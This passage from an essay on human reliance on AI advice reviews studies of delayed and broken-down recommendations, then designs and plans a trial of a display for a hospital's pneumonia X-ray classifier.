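The delays worsened ratings only modestly. People found the delayed systems more complex, but the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance. A more important drawback is that overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with a delay and 72 percent without one. The delays seem to have made people more sceptical of all advice, which could do harm with a more accurate AI. The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking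 got the whole decision right 11 percent of the time with a delay and 2 percent without one. Other people improved only from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance.

Designers also have to decide how much to break down the advice. An AI system that reads both an X-ray and a patient's records can give only a merged recommendation or also show what each source suggests by itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested these options on 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw a merged recommendation from a language model. Some also saw separate assessments based on the photos and on the car's specifications, and some saw written explanations. The table gives the share of correct decisions, the study's measure of appropriate reliance.

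| | No explanation | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Merged recommendation only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Separate assessments added | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Written explanations raised the share by 2.1 percentage points with the merged recommendation and 3.8 points with separate assessments. The gains came from people accepting correct advice more often (74.6 percent with explanations compared with 69.9 percent without). Explanations did not make people reject wrong advice more often (37.7 percent compared with 40 percent).

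Separate assessments had a smaller effect on accuracy, 1.4 points without explanations and 3 points with them, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. They also led people to accept right advice more often, from 69.8 to 74.7 percent of the time, but to reject wrong advice less often, from 41.9 to 35.8 percent.

The whole change came from cars on which the two assessments agreed; showing people that the assessments disagreed made no difference. People rejected wrong advice 25 percent of the time when they could see the agreement, compared with 37.5 percent when they couldn't. Yet the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they weren't fully independent. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, showing separate assessments only when they conflict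 and telling users what a conflict means for the AI's reliability.

### A display for the X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital runs the pneumonia classifier on several thousand past films that its doctors had read without help. Scaled down to 100 films, the results match the earlier example. The hospital also separates the films by whether the classifier's confidence was high or low.

| Situation | Films | Classifier right | Doctor right |
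|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, classifier confident | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| They agree, classifier unsure | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| They disagree, classifier confident | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| They disagree, classifier unsure | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 |

The display should begin with the contract: "This classifier was tested on adults at this hospital. It was right on 80 films in 100, and on 67 in 100 of those where it disagreed with the doctor." It should also give the classifier's version and the test date. If nobody has tested the classifier on children, the screen should give no answer for a child's film. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to supply much of this information. According to Günther and colleagues, an amendment has now confirmed the Commission's proposed postponement of these requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

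The doctor records her own reading before she sees the classifier's. Buçinca and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to help, and the screen needs her reading anyway to select the right row of the table. The hospital should make an exception for emergencies. A suspected collapsed lung should appear immediately, because a delay could do more harm than an anchored judgement.

If the classifier is confident and gives the same answer as the doctor, the screen shows only that the answers match. A heatmap would mostly reassure a doctor who has already made up her mind. She will miss the 5 errors in this row that she and the classifier both make. A heatmap might occasionally have exposed one, but the search for false cues before installation is a better way to find them.

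If the classifier agrees with the doctor but has low confidence, the screen shows that both were wrong on half of such films and offers a second reading by a radiologist. It shows no explanation in this case either, because an argument for the shared answer could lead the doctor to decline the second reading. If the radiologist read 8 of these 10 films correctly, rather than 5, the hospital would gain 3 correct readings.

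When the doctor and the classifier disagree, the record gives her a starting point. If the classifier is confident, it has been right on 16 of 18 such films, so she should follow it unless she can see that it is wrong. If it is unsure, she should keep her own answer unless she can confirm what it found. As in the earlier example of displayed confidence, a doctor who only followed the record would get 84 films right. The second readings would raise this to 87, still without an explanation.

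Explanations could then help with at most 6 more films: the 2 on which the classifier is confidently wrong and the 4 on which it is unsure but right. To do so, an explanation has to give the doctor something to check. The screen could show last year's film for comparison and name any drug in the patient's records that the answer depends on. If the film and the records point to different diagnoses, the screen should show this conflict and the classifier's past accuracy on such cases.

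When there is nothing to check, as with a shadow that could be either pneumonia or heart failure, the hospital should show the record without an explanation. It should also leave out any explanation that stays much the same when engineers scramble the model, since it can't be describing what the model does.

### A trial of the display

All this is guesswork until doctors have used it. A trial should recruit the hospital's own doctors, unlike most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It should use old films with confirmed diagnoses, so that no patient is at risk, and exclude any that went into the table. The mix of easy and hard films should match that of an ordinary month, so that errors are no more common than they would be at work.

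The hospital would divide the doctors at random into four groups:

1. Doctors see the classifier's answer and score from the start, as in many existing products.
2. Doctors record a reading first, then see the answer and the record for that situation.
3. Doctors see the same as the second group, plus explanations when they disagree with the classifier.
4. Doctors see the same as the third group, except that the explanations come from other patients' films.

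If the second group gets more films right than the first, the record and the early reading are worth keeping. If the third group does better than the second, the explanations help. The fourth group's results show whether the content of the explanations matters.

The trial should report two main results separately, the share of right advice that doctors accept and the share of wrong advice that they resist. Someone who goes only by the record scores 80 percent on both, accepting 16 of 20 right answers and resisting 8 of 10 wrong ones. The trial needs about 200 cases of wrong advice in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 90 percent in the share resisted. The advice is wrong on 10 of every 100 films, so each group has to read about 2,000, for example 20 doctors reading 100 each. The actual number needed is somewhat higher because the same doctor's decisions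 tend to resemble each other.

The hospital should also record how long each film takes, how often doctors ask for a second reading, and how many shared errors those readings catch. Towards the end, it could run Jacovi and colleagues' three-step test with a weaker classifier, letting the doctors learn the diagnoses. It should repeat the main comparison after several months of use, when the display is no longer new. If the explanations still don't help doctors reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice, the hospital should remove them and keep the record.
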